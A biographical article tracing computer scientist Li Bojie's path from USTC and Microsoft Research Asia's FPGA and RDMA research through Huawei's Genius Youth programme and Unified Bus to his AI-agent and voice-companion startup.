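# Li Bojie's career: USTC, Microsoft Research Asia, Huawei and AI startups

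## Studies at USTC and doctoral research with Microsoft Research Asia, 2010–2019

Li Bojie (李博杰, born in 1992) is a Chinese computer scientist who built fast data-centre networks before turning to AI agents, systems in which an AI model takes actions such as making phone calls to complete a task. The wider public knows him mainly because Huawei put him on its first list of "Genius Youth" recruits in 2019 and because his complaint about a job interview at the AI company DeepSeek spread across the Chinese internet in the summer of 2026. Engineers also read his free book on AI agents, which gathered 28,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in two weeks, according to *我所知道的李博杰* ("The Li Bojie I Know"), a September 2026 profile by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. Someone who has known Li for years told the site that the public misjudges him, partly because outsiders find his recognised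 results hard to read. Much of that work dates from his doctorate.

### FPGAs, programmable network cards and RDMA

An ordinary processor has fixed circuits and works through a list of instructions. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip of small logic blocks that an engineer can rewire after manufacture, so the whole chip can be dedicated to one task, such as encrypting network traffic. Its clock is slow, about 200 MHz compared with 2 to 3 GHz for a server processor, but thousands of its blocks can work at once, and a design that uses them all can far outperform the processor.

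A programmable network card connects a server to the network and also carries an FPGA or a processor, which can do work that the server's main processor would otherwise do. Microsoft was an early and heavy user of FPGAs in its data centres, which is largely why Li ended up there.

RDMA, or remote direct memory access, lets one computer read or write another's memory without involving that machine's processor. This saves a great deal of time, but the commands do little more than read or write bytes at a given address. Li worked on this limitation during his doctorate and returned to RDMA in a 2026 paper.

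### Undergraduate years

Li entered the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei in 2010 through its School of the Gifted Young. At high school in Shijiazhuang, he had written 《骗分导论》 (roughly, "An Introduction to Scrounging Marks"), a guide to programming contests that later contestants often cited.

Li started in mathematics. Feng and Chen quote him in *Interview with Huawei ‘Genius Youth’ Li Bojie (Part 1)* as saying that he did poorly in calculus and linear algebra and probably would not have achieved much if he had stayed. He moved to computer science in the first term of his second year. He failed three courses and graduated with a grade average of 3.33.

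Li's work outside class mattered more than his courses. He arrived knowing no Linux commands, and the university's Linux User Group at first had no place for a beginner. Older students taught him, and by May 2012 he was the group's president, a post he held for a year, according to his website. He also worked on a blog-hosting service for students and turned eight discarded servers into a small cloud that eventually ran two to three thousand containers, which are isolated environments for running programs.

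Li told Feng and Chen that work on USTC's course-review site began around 2015, when he was already a doctoral student, though interviewers tend to group it with these undergraduate projects. Zhang Jingning came up with the idea and designed the product and its user-facing pages, while Li and his roommate Chang Zhen built the server side and the database. Students had written more than 30,000 reviews on the site by the time of the interview.

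Li got to Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA), a laboratory in Beijing, more or less by accident. In a June blog post written weeks after the event, Li (2013) said he had planned to take a guaranteed graduate place and work for a student startup. Then his class adviser mentioned a Microsoft award worth 5,000 yuan. He wrote a two-page résumé in one evening, handed it in a day late, and learned only afterwards that the award was tied to a selection for the laboratory, for which about 67 people had applied. A profile by Microsoft Research Asia (2017) says he originally planned to study abroad. The two accounts are consistent if his plan changed, and Li told the USTC Graduate Student Union (2018) that it did, and that he cancelled his registration for the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, when he joined the startup.

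By Li's account, his grades were below the 3.7 or 3.8 average usually required for the joint doctoral programme, but two MSRA researchers, Zhang Yongguang and Tan Kun, chose him because of the blog platform, the cloud and similar projects. He began as an intern in July 2013.

### The joint doctorate

Students in the joint programme earned a USTC degree but did their research at Microsoft's laboratory, with a supervisor at each institution. Li's supervisors were Enhong Chen at USTC and Lintao Zhang at MSRA. His doctorate ran from September 2014 to June 2019, according to his CV (Li, 2025). He spent most of the first year away from the laboratory, returned to its wireless and networking group in July 2015, and moved to the systems group in autumn 2016. Tan Kun, who publishes as Kun Tan and was later Li's superior at Huawei, advised him in the networking group, and Zhang advised him in the systems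 group.

Li traces his choice of subject to 2012, when he was mining Bitcoin with graphics chips and FPGAs and noticed how much customised hardware outperformed an ordinary processor. In an interview with the USTC Graduate Student Union, which he reposted in January 2018, he said he would not work on AI because, although it was popular, he was not good at it.

### ClickNP

Cloud companies run many customers on shared machines, with network functions such as firewalls, load balancers and encryption gateways between them. Most providers had moved these functions from dedicated hardware into software, because software is easy to change. Li, Tan and colleagues (2016) reported in *ClickNP*, a paper for the networking conference SIGCOMM, that software usually needed several processor cores to handle 10 gigabits per second, while new links carried 40 to 100. The software also added delays of tens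 of microseconds to milliseconds, which varied from packet to packet.

An FPGA could do the job faster, but programming one meant describing gates, registers and clocks in a hardware language that few software engineers could write. ClickNP was an attempt to let them use a language similar to C.

The programmer writes small units called elements, each with one simple task. An element has private variables, input and output ports, and three routines. One runs at the start, one runs repeatedly on incoming data, and one handles commands from the server. The paper's example, a packet counter, reads a piece of data, adds one if it marks the start of a packet, and sends the data on.

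Channels connect the elements. Each channel is a first-in, first-out queue that holds data in 64-byte units, and a short script defines the connections. In the example, packets go from the network port to the counter and then to a splitter, which sends one copy back to the network and another to a logger. The programmer marks the logger with the word "host" so that it runs on the server's processor instead of the FPGA. This also helps with debugging, since the programmer can move a faulty element to the processor, where ordinary tools work.

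The compiler then splits the program, sending the server parts to a normal C compiler and the FPGA parts to commercial tools that turn C into hardware descriptions. Each element on the FPGA becomes its own block of circuitry. The blocks can all run at once because they share only the queues between them.

Much of the paper is about recovering speed that those commercial tools leave unused. For example, an element that keeps a counter in memory has to read the old value, add one and write the result before handling the next packet, so each packet takes two clock cycles. ClickNP holds the new value in a register and delays the write until the next read. If the next packet needs the same counter, the element takes the value from the register. If it needs a different one, the read and the delayed write use different memory addresses and can happen at the same time. In both cases the element handles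 one packet per cycle. With this and similar techniques, individual elements ran 7 to 157 times faster than the team's first FPGA versions.

Li and colleagues tested ClickNP on 16 Dell servers, using FPGA boards with two 40-gigabit ports each. They built five applications and compared three of them with standard software.

| Function | ClickNP | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall, 64-byte packets | 56.4 million packets/s; 1.23 µs delay | about 18 million (Click with DPDK) or 2.67 million (Linux); delay up to 50 µs |
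| Encryption gateway | 37.8 Gbps with 1,500-byte packets; 13 µs | at most 0.63 Gbps; up to 5 ms |
| Load balancer | 51.2 million packets/s, falling to 11 million with 32 million connections; 4 µs | 0.2 million packets/s; about 50 µs |

The firewall kept up with everything the test generator could send. The paper's best-known throughput figure, 200 million packets per second, is what the circuits can process when they aren't limited by a network port. Its best-known latency figure, under two microseconds, applies to the firewall but not to the gateway or the load balancer, although Li's CV omits that qualification.

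Compiling a design took one to two hours. The generated circuits usually took up more of the chip than an expert's hand-written ones, with up to 3.4 times as many lookup tables (the basic logic units) for the larger modules in the comparison.

The CV also describes the project as acceleration for the network platform of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but the project's own *FAQ for ClickNP* answers the question of production use with "Not yet". According to the summary of a talk, *Implementing ClickNP* (2017), the project took eight months of work and 20,000 lines of code before the paper, and afterwards became a general FPGA programming framework for the research team. Li and Tan wrote the paper with Enhong Chen and Renqian Luo of USTC, Yanqing Peng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Peng Cheng, Layong Luo, Yongqiang Xiong and Ningyi Xu of Microsoft.

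### KV-Direct

Li's next project grew out of ClickNP and used the same kind of card for a different job, running a key-value store. A key-value store is a very large lookup table in memory that returns the value filed under a given key, such as a customer number. Websites used such stores for quick access to popular data. By 2017 they were also used for machine learning and graph computation, which involved huge numbers of tiny reads and writes.

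In *KV-Direct*, a paper for the operating-systems conference SOSP, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2017) found that one processor core could fetch 29.3 million random 64-byte blocks from memory per second but complete only 5.5 million key-value operations, because each operation took about 100 nanoseconds of computation between fetches. RDMA avoids the server's processor, but the client then has to find the right address itself, and a write can take several trips across the network and require a way to keep other clients from interfering.

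KV-Direct runs the lookup on the server's network card. The client sends "get this key" or "put this value under that key", and the card's FPGA works out the memory addresses and reads or writes the value. The data stays in the server's main memory because the store takes up 64 gigabytes and the card has only 4.

Every lookup has to cross PCIe, the connection between the card and the server's memory, which becomes the new bottleneck. One PCIe link could in theory carry 87 million 64-byte reads per second. Each read takes about 1.05 microseconds to come back, so the card must keep roughly 92 reads in flight to fill the link. The team's FPGA could track only 64, which limited each of the card's two links to about 60 million reads per second. Any design that used several memory accesses per operation would waste most of that capacity.

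A single "get" request goes through the system like this:

1. The request arrives in a network packet, usually with many others, and the FPGA unpacks it.
2. The FPGA checks whether an unfinished operation might involve the same key. If so, the request waits in a small table on the chip.
3. Otherwise the FPGA computes a hash of the key, a number that points to one 64-byte bucket in memory.
4. It fetches that bucket, either from the server's memory over PCIe or from a copy on the card.
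5. If the pair is small, the value is in the bucket. If not, the bucket holds a pointer and a second fetch follows.
6. The card sends the value to the client and also passes it to any requests that were waiting for that key.

Most gets on small pairs therefore need one memory access, and most puts need two, a read and a write.

The second and sixth steps make up the out-of-order engine. A get that follows a put on the same key has to return the new value. The simple way to guarantee this is to stop everything until the put is done, but with one very popular key that gave 0.94 million operations per second. KV-Direct instead lets unrelated requests go ahead of the waiting ones. When the first result comes back, the waiting requests run directly on it, one per clock cycle, without accessing memory again. This raised the rate on a single key to 180 million operations per second, 191 times as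 high.

Caching is less obvious than it looks. The card's own memory is no faster than its two PCIe links together (12.8 against about 13.2 gigabytes per second), so sending every request there first would only move the queue. The designers let the card's memory cache a fixed share of addresses and sent the remaining requests straight to the server. If *l* is that share, *h* the fraction of those requests that find their data on the card, and *D* and *P* the speeds of the card's memory and of PCIe, the load balances when

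*l* / *D* = (1 − *l* × *h*) / *P*

In the test with a few very popular keys, *l* and *h* were both about 0.6, so the load was nearly even, with about 60 per cent of requests using the card's memory and 64 per cent using PCIe (a miss uses both).

The team measured up to 180 million reads or 114 million writes per second from one card, using ten-byte key-value pairs and a workload in which a few keys were popular. Li and colleagues equated this to the throughput of 36 processor cores. Ten cards in one server reached 1.22 billion reads or 610 million writes per second while drawing 357 watts. Li illustrated the result for Microsoft Research Asia by saying that one such server could let everyone in China grab a train ticket every second. This comparison fits the read figure better than the write figure, although booking a seat changes the record and is therefore a write.

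One KV-Direct card was only about 30 per cent faster on reads than MICA, a strong software rival running on 24 cores. The "order of magnitude" in the paper comes from putting ten cards in one machine. The power saving is a stronger result. The system performed about three times as many operations per watt as the next best one, though the team had to estimate some rivals' numbers on similar hardware. The Morning Paper's *KV-Direct* (2017), a post on a computer-science research blog, relied on the paper's own measurements and judged that none of the in-memory stores the blog had covered before compared with this one.

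Li shares first authorship with Zhenyuan Ruan, another intern, though his CV lists him simply as "first author". Their co-authors were Wencong Xiao, Yuanwei Lu, Yongqiang Xiong, Andrew Putnam, Enhong Chen and Lintao Zhang.

### SocksDirect and 1Pipe

Li presented *SocksDirect* at SIGCOMM in 2019 with co-first author Tianyi Cui and with Zibo Wang, Wei Bai and Lintao Zhang. The system speeds up sockets, the standard interface through which programs exchange data. It bypasses most of the operating system, using shared memory within a machine and RDMA between machines, and runs existing Linux programs unchanged. According to Li's doctoral thesis, it carried 7 to 20 times as many messages as Linux and cut delay to between 1/17 and 1/35 of Linux's. Microsoft's web page for the paper shows these figures as "720x" and "1735x" because the dashes are missing.

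*1Pipe* (Li, Zuo et al., 2021) appeared at SIGCOMM when Li was at Huawei, but he and his co-authors Gefei Zuo, Wei Bai and Lintao Zhang did the work at Microsoft. The system makes every receiver in a data centre process messages in the same order. Senders stamp each message with the time, and a receiver holds it until the switches confirm that no earlier message is still on the way. On 32 servers, the system handled 80 million messages per second per machine, and its basic service added at most 10 microseconds of delay.

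### Awards

Li received the Microsoft Research Asia Fellowship in October 2017. According to his CV, he was one of ten doctoral students across Asia to receive it. His thesis, on data-centre systems built around programmable network cards, won the ACM China Doctoral Dissertation Award, which went to two people nationwide. The award is dated December 2019 on his CV, and according to his website, ACM China issued it in July 2021.

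## Huawei and the Genius Youth label, 2019–2023

Li finished his doctorate in 2019 with job offers from several companies, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. According to Wang's (2024) magazine profile, *Sending Signals to Aliens, Unwilling to Be Flattened by Life*, he scored the companies on the things he cared about and chose Huawei, which had the highest total. He started in June, after the United States had announced sanctions on Huawei on 16 May. Li remembered eating in the canteen while a television showed the latest news about the sanctions.

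### The programme and its pay

In June 2019, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told senior managers that the company would hire 20 to 30 "genius youths" from around the world that year and wanted 200 to 300 more the next. This account comes from *AI时代，"天才少年"是不是终身 title？* ("Is 'Genius Youth' a Title for Life in the AI Era?"), a 2026 commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. ITPro's 2019 report *Huawei offers six-figure salaries in a bid to poach international students* also gives the target of 20 to 30.

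Ren set up the programme after the US commerce department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Offers Over Five Times the Going Salary to Lure Top Talent* (2023). Candidates did not need an advanced degree, but Huawei wanted people with special achievements in subjects such as mathematics, materials or computer science, and preferred those with scientific breakthroughs, patents, papers in leading journals or international prizes.

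The programme became famous in July 2019, when Huawei announced salaries for eight graduates. The salaries ranged from 896,000 yuan (about $130,000) to 2.01 million yuan (about $290,000), according to China Daily's *Huawei welcomes remarkable graduates with competitive salaries*. Yicai reporter Liao (2019) wrote in *Huawei to Entice Global PhD Grads With USD290,000 Salaries* that four would earn more than 1.4 million yuan. The highest of the three pay bands ran from 1.82 to 2.01 million yuan.

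Alibaba started a similar scheme in 2011 and Baidu in 2017, but Huawei made some recruits' names and salaries public, and 雷峰网 attributes the Huawei programme's fame largely to that. The Huxiu commentary treats the whole programme as partly a publicity exercise, meant to prove that Huawei could still attract the best people under sanctions. The timing is consistent with this, though Ren gave his staff a different reason.

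### How Li got the label

Li told 雷峰网 that he joined Huawei through ordinary campus hiring, along with several thousand other graduates, and that none of them knew about the Genius Youth programme when they joined. The usual account is that Huawei recruited him as a Genius Youth, and Wang calls him the first one.

Li was having lunch in the canteen when a colleague told him he had become a Genius Youth. He did not know what this meant, so the colleague sent him to the company intranet, where the top item was a post from the boss listing names. By Li's account, Huawei launched the programme after the hiring season had ended, so it picked from the doctoral graduates who had just started work. It chose 24 people in three rounds. Headquarters made the decision, and even the personnel staff in Li's department learned of it from the post.

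Press reports from 2019 support the order of events, since Liao described the best-paid graduates as having already started at Huawei that year. The figure of 24 comes from Li alone, but it falls within Ren's target. It also fits the announcement of eight, if those eight were chosen in one of the three rounds. In that case, "first batch", which newspapers still applied to Li in July 2026, could mean either those eight people or everyone chosen in 2019, and only the second meaning clearly includes him.

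Li had described the programme a little differently in August 2023, in a video interview by Bao Bao Ba 2022 (2023), a creator on the video site Bilibili. He said it was a special offer made at recruitment, and that recruits were ordinary employees afterwards. This description fits later intakes better than his own, although he was talking about the programme in general.

Li (2026) makes a stronger claim in his CV, where he describes himself as one of four "top-tier" talents selected from "ten thousands" of campus hires in 2019, a much larger intake than the several thousand he mentioned to 雷峰网. According to Huxiu, only four people received the top pay band in the programme's first four years: Zhang Ji, Zhong Zhao, Qin Tong and Zuo Pengfei. Other sources support most of that list. EyeShenzhen (2021) reported that Zhang and Zuo were offered 2.01 million yuan and that Zhang joined in 2020. *PhD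 alumnus Tong QIN has been Hired by Huawei*, a page from HKUST, his university, also puts Qin in the top band.

Li would also belong on Huxiu's list if he started on 2 million yuan, the figure in Wang's profile. Either the list is incomplete or that figure is too high. The list has more independent support, so the CV's "one of 4" is doubtful.

### Criticism inside Huawei

Soon after the names came out, an employee who had joined earlier attacked the selection on the intranet under their own name. The employee went through the chosen graduates' CVs one by one and questioned their ability. The post caused a stir, according to 雷峰网, because the critic was a strong researcher.

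Ren explained his reasons when he met the group at Huawei's Beijing research institute. He asked the head of human resources what grade the company would give Huo Qubing, a Han-dynasty general who won his great victories at about twenty. The man answered grade 19. This was generous by Huawei's standards, since doctoral graduates commonly start at grade 17 and middle management begins at 19, but Ren rebuked him for it. Huawei had grown so large that young people had to wait their turn, and Ren wanted a way for the best of them to rise quickly.

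The label could also make work harder. Another former Genius Youth told 雷峰网 that older colleagues who thought they had contributed just as much sometimes resented the publicity and the pay. Li had an easier time, and credited Tan Kun, his former adviser at Microsoft and by then his department head, with keeping most of the complaints away from him. Even so, Li dislikes the label, and joked to the site that he was middle-aged.

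### AKG and Li's posts at Huawei

Li's first project, from June 2019 to April 2020, was a compiler for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. AI models consist of many mathematical operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and each operation needs a small low-level program called a kernel. The kernel must be closely fitted to the chip, splitting the data into blocks and moving each block through several layers of memory in a way that keeps the calculating circuits busy. AKG (Automatic Kernel Generation) produces such kernels from the operation's mathematical formula.

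AKG uses polyhedral compilation, which treats every step of a nested loop as a point in a geometric shape. The compiler can then reorder or group the steps by transforming the shape, while checking that no step runs before the results it depends on are ready. The two most important transformations here are tiling, which cuts the shape into blocks small enough for fast memory, and fusion, which merges neighbouring loops so that intermediate results stay in that memory. According to the abstract on Li's blog, AKG combines complex forms of both.

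The paper appeared in 2021 at PLDI, a conference on programming languages, with Jie Zhao as first author and Li as the second of thirteen. Li told Bao Bao Ba 2022 that most new employees got a small part of a project, while he was given responsibility for a key module straight away. In the summary at the top of his CV, Li says he led a team of 15 on AKG. In the detailed entry, he describes the 15 developers' work more narrowly as "dynamic shape", the case in which the compiler does not know the size of the data in advance.

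Li then moved to networking, working in the Computer Network and Protocol Laboratory, part of the Central Software Institute in Huawei's research arm, the 2012 Laboratories. A February 2021 notice on his blog lists him as a senior research engineer. He later became an assistant scientist and then deputy chief expert, a sequence that iFeng Tech's *被天才少年指责“最不专业”的DeepSeek，面试到底是什么水平？* (2026) also gives. Liang's article for Sohu Technology, *Young People Diving into AI*, reports that he was at grade 20 and had more than 20 company awards when he left. The podcast host Hunter Leslie, who had also worked at Huawei, said that grade was very hard to reach in about three years, the time it took Li.

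Research at Huawei differed from research at Microsoft. In *Interview with Huawei ‘Genius Youth’ Li Bojie (Part 2)* (Feng, Chen and Su, 2025), Li said that his department typically worked a year ahead of the market and then had half a year to commercialize the result. The cloud, phone, storage and AI departments all brought it requests, and he worried that the group would become an in-house contractor. He also had to manage people and had a team meeting every morning. At first he was so shy that he asked his boss to phone colleagues he had not met.

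### The problem Unified Bus solves

Training a large AI model can take ten thousand processors or more, and they have to exchange data constantly. Inside a server they use a bus, such as PCIe or Nvidia's NVLink. Devices on a bus share one set of memory addresses and can reach each other in nanoseconds, but a bus connects only a few devices over a short distance. Servers exchange data over a network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, which can connect tens of thousands of machines but takes microseconds or even milliseconds to deliver a message. A program therefore has to deal with two very different systems, and it slows down whenever it needs data from outside its own server.

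Unified Bus (灵衢, UB) gives software one way to reach devices, whether they are connected by a circuit board inside a cabinet or by a long optical fibre. The physical links still differ, as Li (2025) explains in an essay on the design, but UB hides the difference from the program. Any processor, memory unit or storage device can read or write another's memory as if it were local, without going through the other machine's main processor. A server that runs short of memory can borrow some from an idle one.

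Scale causes a second problem. RDMA, the older technique for reading another machine's memory, needs a connection for each pair that communicates. The network card keeps a record of every connection in its small on-chip memory, including which packets have arrived and which it must send again. If *n* programs all talk to one another, the number of connections is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

which is almost 50 million for 10,000 programs. UB replaces the connection with a "Jetty", which works like a public dock where ships from anywhere can land. Each program needs its own Jetty instead of a private shipping lane to every other program, so 10,000 programs can manage with 10,000. A separate transport layer deals with lost packets.

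When one machine writes directly into another's memory, the receiver does not know that anything has arrived. Li compares this to putting a large file on a cloud drive and then having to email the recipient. UB has a single operation in which the hardware writes the data and then puts a notice in the receiver's queue, with room for an eight-byte note. This saves a second message and prevents the notice from arriving before the data.

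The designers also had to prevent deadlock. If four switches form a ring and all their buffers are full, each may wait for the next to make room, and nothing moves. UB can restrict routes so that no such loop forms, or give different kinds of traffic separate buffers. As a last resort, it drops a packet that has waited too long.

### What Huawei has published and what Li did

Heng Liao, chief scientist of Huawei's chip company HiSilicon, presented the technology in August 2025 at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. The slides, *UB-mesh* (Liao, 2025), described AI systems growing from 8 chips to a million, with the delay per hop falling from microseconds to 150 nanoseconds. By late September Huawei had released the protocol, a document of more than 500 pages. It released version 2.0.1 on 30 May 2026, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode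 Specification (Download Included)*.

Li reports in his essay that a system of 8,192 processors keeps more than 90 per cent of the ideal speed-up, that a processor can fetch a small item from remote memory in hundreds of nanoseconds, and that the optical links average more than 6,000 hours between failures. He had not worked on interconnects for over two years when he wrote it, so these figures describe Huawei's finished product and are not his own measurements.

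Li was one of several architects on the project, and the part he clearly led was a software team of 25. His CV describes him as a "key architect" who led a global team of that size, while in the essay he calls himself a "small foot soldier" who was there in the early days. About a dozen architects began the work around a whiteboard, when many people thought eight processors in one server were enough. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, Huawei took the idea seriously and the project grew to thousands of people. Li told Bao Bao Ba 2022 that Tan and a chief scientist named Liao personally led the design. He credits Cheng Chuanning with the name "Jetty".

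That team built uRPC, a system that lets a program call a function on another machine as if it were local. According to Li's CV, uRPC has 5 to 10 times the performance of gRPC, a widely used equivalent, with a delay under 5 microseconds over RDMA. He told Feng and colleagues that it was 10 to 100 times faster than traditional TCP in data centres, and that on phones it cut the time to upload photos from ten seconds to one. These figures all come from Li and use different baselines. His CV also lists a cache for remote memory that made the database Redis 21 to 45 per cent faster, which was only 2.5 per cent slower than with local memory.

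Li's CV lists *1Pipe* among the Unified Bus publications, but it was a Microsoft project. *FastWake* (2023) dates from his years at Huawei, and he wrote it with Tan and four others for APNet, an Asia-Pacific networking workshop. A program waiting for an RDMA message can check for it repeatedly, which is fast but keeps a processor core busy, or sleep until a hardware interrupt wakes it. Sleeping frees the core for other programs but adds delay. *FastWake* re-examines the software involved in waking the program, to reduce that delay.

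### Leaving Huawei

According to Liang, Li first thought about resigning in September 2022, when he became interested in what people could build with AI. ChatGPT came out that November, and he was soon spending two or three hours a day testing it. Wang dates his decision to resign to ChatGPT's launch. According to both, he had to hand in his resignation four times. Each time his managers raised new objections, asking what advantage he had over everyone else rushing into AI, where the money would come from, and how he would recruit and manage people. They also told him that if he wanted to get rich, he shouldn't start a company. He submitted the fourth resignation after agreeing in June 2023 to start a business with a friend, and left in July.

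According to Wang, Li was by then earning about 3 million yuan a year, up from 2 million when he joined. Li reposted the profile on his website with a note praising it and did not correct the figure, but this only weakly confirms it. Huxiu repeats the figure only as the one the media usually give.

Li told Bao Bao Ba 2022 a month after leaving Huawei that his managers had treated him well and that he would certainly have stayed if he had wanted to continue in networking. But he saw large models as a key trend for the next five to ten years. He also saw himself as a pure technical expert with no product or business experience, and wanted to build something from beginning to end. He said in a podcast interview from late 2024, *R&D Positions Must Embrace AI, Then Spend the Remaining Time Doing Experiments*, that he had wanted to experience a different life and to help AI benefit humanity.

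He thought it unethical to look for investors while Huawei was still paying him, so he left without any.

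## The first startup: Logenic AI and Metagent, 2023–2024

Li's first company goes by different names in different accounts. Liang, who visited its office for Sohu Technology, called it Logenic AI, while 雷峰网 calls it Metagent. In his CV, Li (2026) lists only a "Stealth Web3 + AI Startup", where he was co-founder and chief technology officer from August 2023 to October 2024. (Web3 is a loose name for online services built on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies.)

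Logenic AI and Metagent are almost certainly the same company. Wang's profile lists Zhuang Siyuan as Li's partner in Logenic, and 雷峰网's lists Zhuang as co-founder of Metagent. In his 2024 podcast interview, Li said that he and "Siyuan" picked their first name, Logenic, before they knew what they wanted to do. He said they kept changing direction and eventually took a more specific name, which they had not made public. The CV entry also lists Metagent's best-known customer, the companion app Candy AI. Sources give founding dates from June to August 2023, probably because Li agreed to the venture in June and left Huawei in July.

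Zhuang knew far more about language models than Li did. He had also studied at USTC, four years behind Li, and was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley (completed in June 2024, according to his website). He belonged to LMSYS, the research group that released Vicuna, an early open chatbot, in March 2023. He also worked on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by having people compare their answers.

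The company began with its two founders and never had more than eight people, according to 雷峰网, which puts its revenue at several million dollars but doesn't give the period. Li told Feng and colleagues that he had expected hiring to be easy. Huawei's name had attracted applicants and its personnel department had screened them, but at the startup he read the résumés and made the calls himself. Buying a few servers and getting them into a data centre took two months.

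### What an agent does

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't check the weather or phone a restaurant by itself. An AI agent adds a program that runs tools for these tasks. The model writes out which tool to use and what input to give it, the program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next step. This repeats until the task is done.

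Li gave Feng and colleagues the example of an assistant that answers questions about years of study notes. The notes are too long for the model to read at once, so the assistant searches them, pulls out the relevant parts and drafts an answer. If something is missing, it searches again in a different way or asks the user what they meant.

Li first tested the startup's own agent on 25 September 2023, over lunch in Newport Beach, California. It could handle images, voice and text. On his website, 01.me (2023), he wrote that he had given it the personality of a cheerful young Google programmer who liked travel and was "not so submissive". He had also fed it his blog, and thought it knew him better than many ordinary friends.

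### From an operating system to avatars

The first product was meant to be a "large model operating system", which Li described to Bao Bao Ba 2022 in August 2023 as a layer of software between models and the applications built on them. It would deal with high costs, invented answers, security problems and models that drifted off task during long jobs. By his figures, having GPT-4 read a research paper cost $10, and making a seven-and-a-half-minute video with Runway cost $95. He said his team could make a model run two to four times as fast and train small models to do work that usually needed large ones.

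The founders could not find a workable business model for this or raise money, according to 雷峰网. Wang's account is somewhat different. He says they first wanted to build their own large model but gave up because too many richer companies were doing the same. By April 2024, when Wang interviewed him, Li was talking about a review site for every kind of AI model, inspired by USTC's course reviews and Chatbot Arena. Since nobody pays for a public ranking, he hoped to turn it into a "Google for AI models" that would carry out requests, such as one for a particular video.

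Contract work kept the company going in the meantime, mostly generating images for other businesses. It led to the first product that sold.

The team sold anime avatars in bulk, making them with Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that generates images from written descriptions. Similar descriptions can produce images in different styles, which is a problem for a customer who wants a large set, so the team first trained the model further to keep to one style.

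This is probably the "NFT generation pipeline" in Li's CV. An NFT is a blockchain record that marks someone as the owner of a digital item, often a picture from a large matching set. Li says the pipeline created digital assets worth more than $30 million. The company's income was much smaller than that.

### Games and voice companions

The team next tried interactive games run by AI, but its demo did not impress the people who played it. 雷峰网 attributes the failure to the team's limited grasp of player psychology and of what makes a game fun. Li admitted he had only half learned how games work.

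Real-time voice companions went better. In a long essay based on a December 2023 talk, Li (2024) explained how to build a voice call by chaining together existing open models, with text passing between them. He gave a delay for each step:

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Wait to make sure the caller has finished speaking | 0.5 s |
| Turn the speech into text | 0.5 s |
| Language model begins its reply | 0.2 s |
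| Language model completes the first sentence, about 20 tokens (word fragments) | 0.4 s |
| Turn that sentence into speech | 0.3 s |
| Network | 0.1 s |

The caller hears the first sentence while the model is still writing the rest, so the length of the full reply hardly affects the delay. Li put the total delay at 1.8 seconds, although his figures add up to 2. ChatGPT's voice calls then took 5 to 10 seconds by his count.

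The team's first demo, at the end of 2023, also had a delay of about 5 seconds. Li worked out how long each calculation should take on the graphics chip and found that it actually took more than ten times as long. Databases, the app and the network also wasted time. One speech service on the American east coast began answering nearby callers in 200 milliseconds but took over 600 for callers on the west coast, though a signal's round trip between the coasts needed only 75. Much of the extra time was spent setting up the connection, a problem Li knew well from his years in networking. By October 2024, he said the total delay was down to 500 or 600 milliseconds on a single gaming graphics card. He said a call cost less than 3 cents an hour, compared with 120 yuan (about $17) for OpenAI's real-time service.

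Customers could also choose whose voice they heard. The best commercial voice-cloning service, ElevenLabs, charged 360 times what Li expected to pay to run an open model called VITS, so the team trained VITS models of its own. The only recordings of a celebrity were usually YouTube interviews, which included other speakers and background noise. The team's software separated speech from noise, cut it into sentences, picked out the right speaker, kept the clearest passages and transcribed them for training. At first, someone had to listen to the results from different stages of training and choose the best. The team later built two more models to do this by scoring likeness and clarity.

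Candy AI adopted the voice system. The more than 100,000 paying subscribers mentioned in Li's CV are Candy AI's customers. Li had also planned his own consumer product. He told Liang that the company would launch a virtual character in the United States and other overseas markets in early 2024, and he hoped to share revenue with Disney and other owners of famous characters. The team eventually decided it was better at supplying technology than at running a consumer app.

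Newer models soon made much of this work unnecessary. By autumn 2024, open voice models could copy a person's voice from a one-minute clip, including the background noise. The same happened with text. The team had trained a small model to talk like Donald Trump, and it got the style right but could fail at primary-school arithmetic. A year later, a good general model could imitate him from a written description alone. Li concluded that small companies should stop trying to improve on models and work on the systems around them, as he had with the delays in voice calls.

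He left in October 2024. The company carried on for about another year and then closed, according to 雷峰网.

### "Interesting" or "useful"

While the products kept changing, Li gave talks about where agents should go. NextCapital's *Chat to the left, Agent to the right* (2023), an account of his talk that November, lists the difficulties he saw, including memory, planning, personality, cost and evaluation. On 21 December he spoke to nearly 200 USTC students and alumni, in person and online, at an event that the USTC Alumni Foundation reported under the title "The Next Stop for AI Agents: Interesting or Useful?" He gave a shorter version on 6 January 2024 at a salon held by the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

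Interesting AI resembles a person, with a memory, a personality and feelings, while useful AI is a tool for getting work done. Li added a second distinction, between fast thinking, which answers at once, and slow thinking, which plans and keeps track of a problem over many steps. ChatGPT was useful and fast. Character AI, where people chat with imitations of celebrities and fictional characters, was interesting and fast. AutoGPT, which breaks a job into stages, was useful and slow, though not yet reliable. Almost nothing was both interesting and slow, and Li wanted to fill that gap. His model was Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, who sorts the hero's email, remembers him and cares about him.

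Li mostly criticized existing AI companions for their poor memory. In his Zhihu talk, *The Next Stop for Generative AI*, Li (2024) described asking Character AI's Elon Musk chatbot the same question five times. It showed no annoyance and answered each time as if the question were new. When he asked about their first meeting, it made something up, and when he asked who it was, it sometimes said GPT or Trump.

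Li blamed the way developers made these characters, by putting a few thousand words of description in front of a general model, which is too little to hold a person's history. Storing every conversation would not solve the problem either, because people don't remember a friend by scrolling back through old messages. He saw memory as compression, and suggested having the agent summarise conversations by topic and look up the relevant summary when needed. He also wanted agents to keep a changing internal state and wake up every hour or so. An agent that was told about a hospital appointment could then ask the next day how it went, and could notice that the user hadn't replied and leave them alone.

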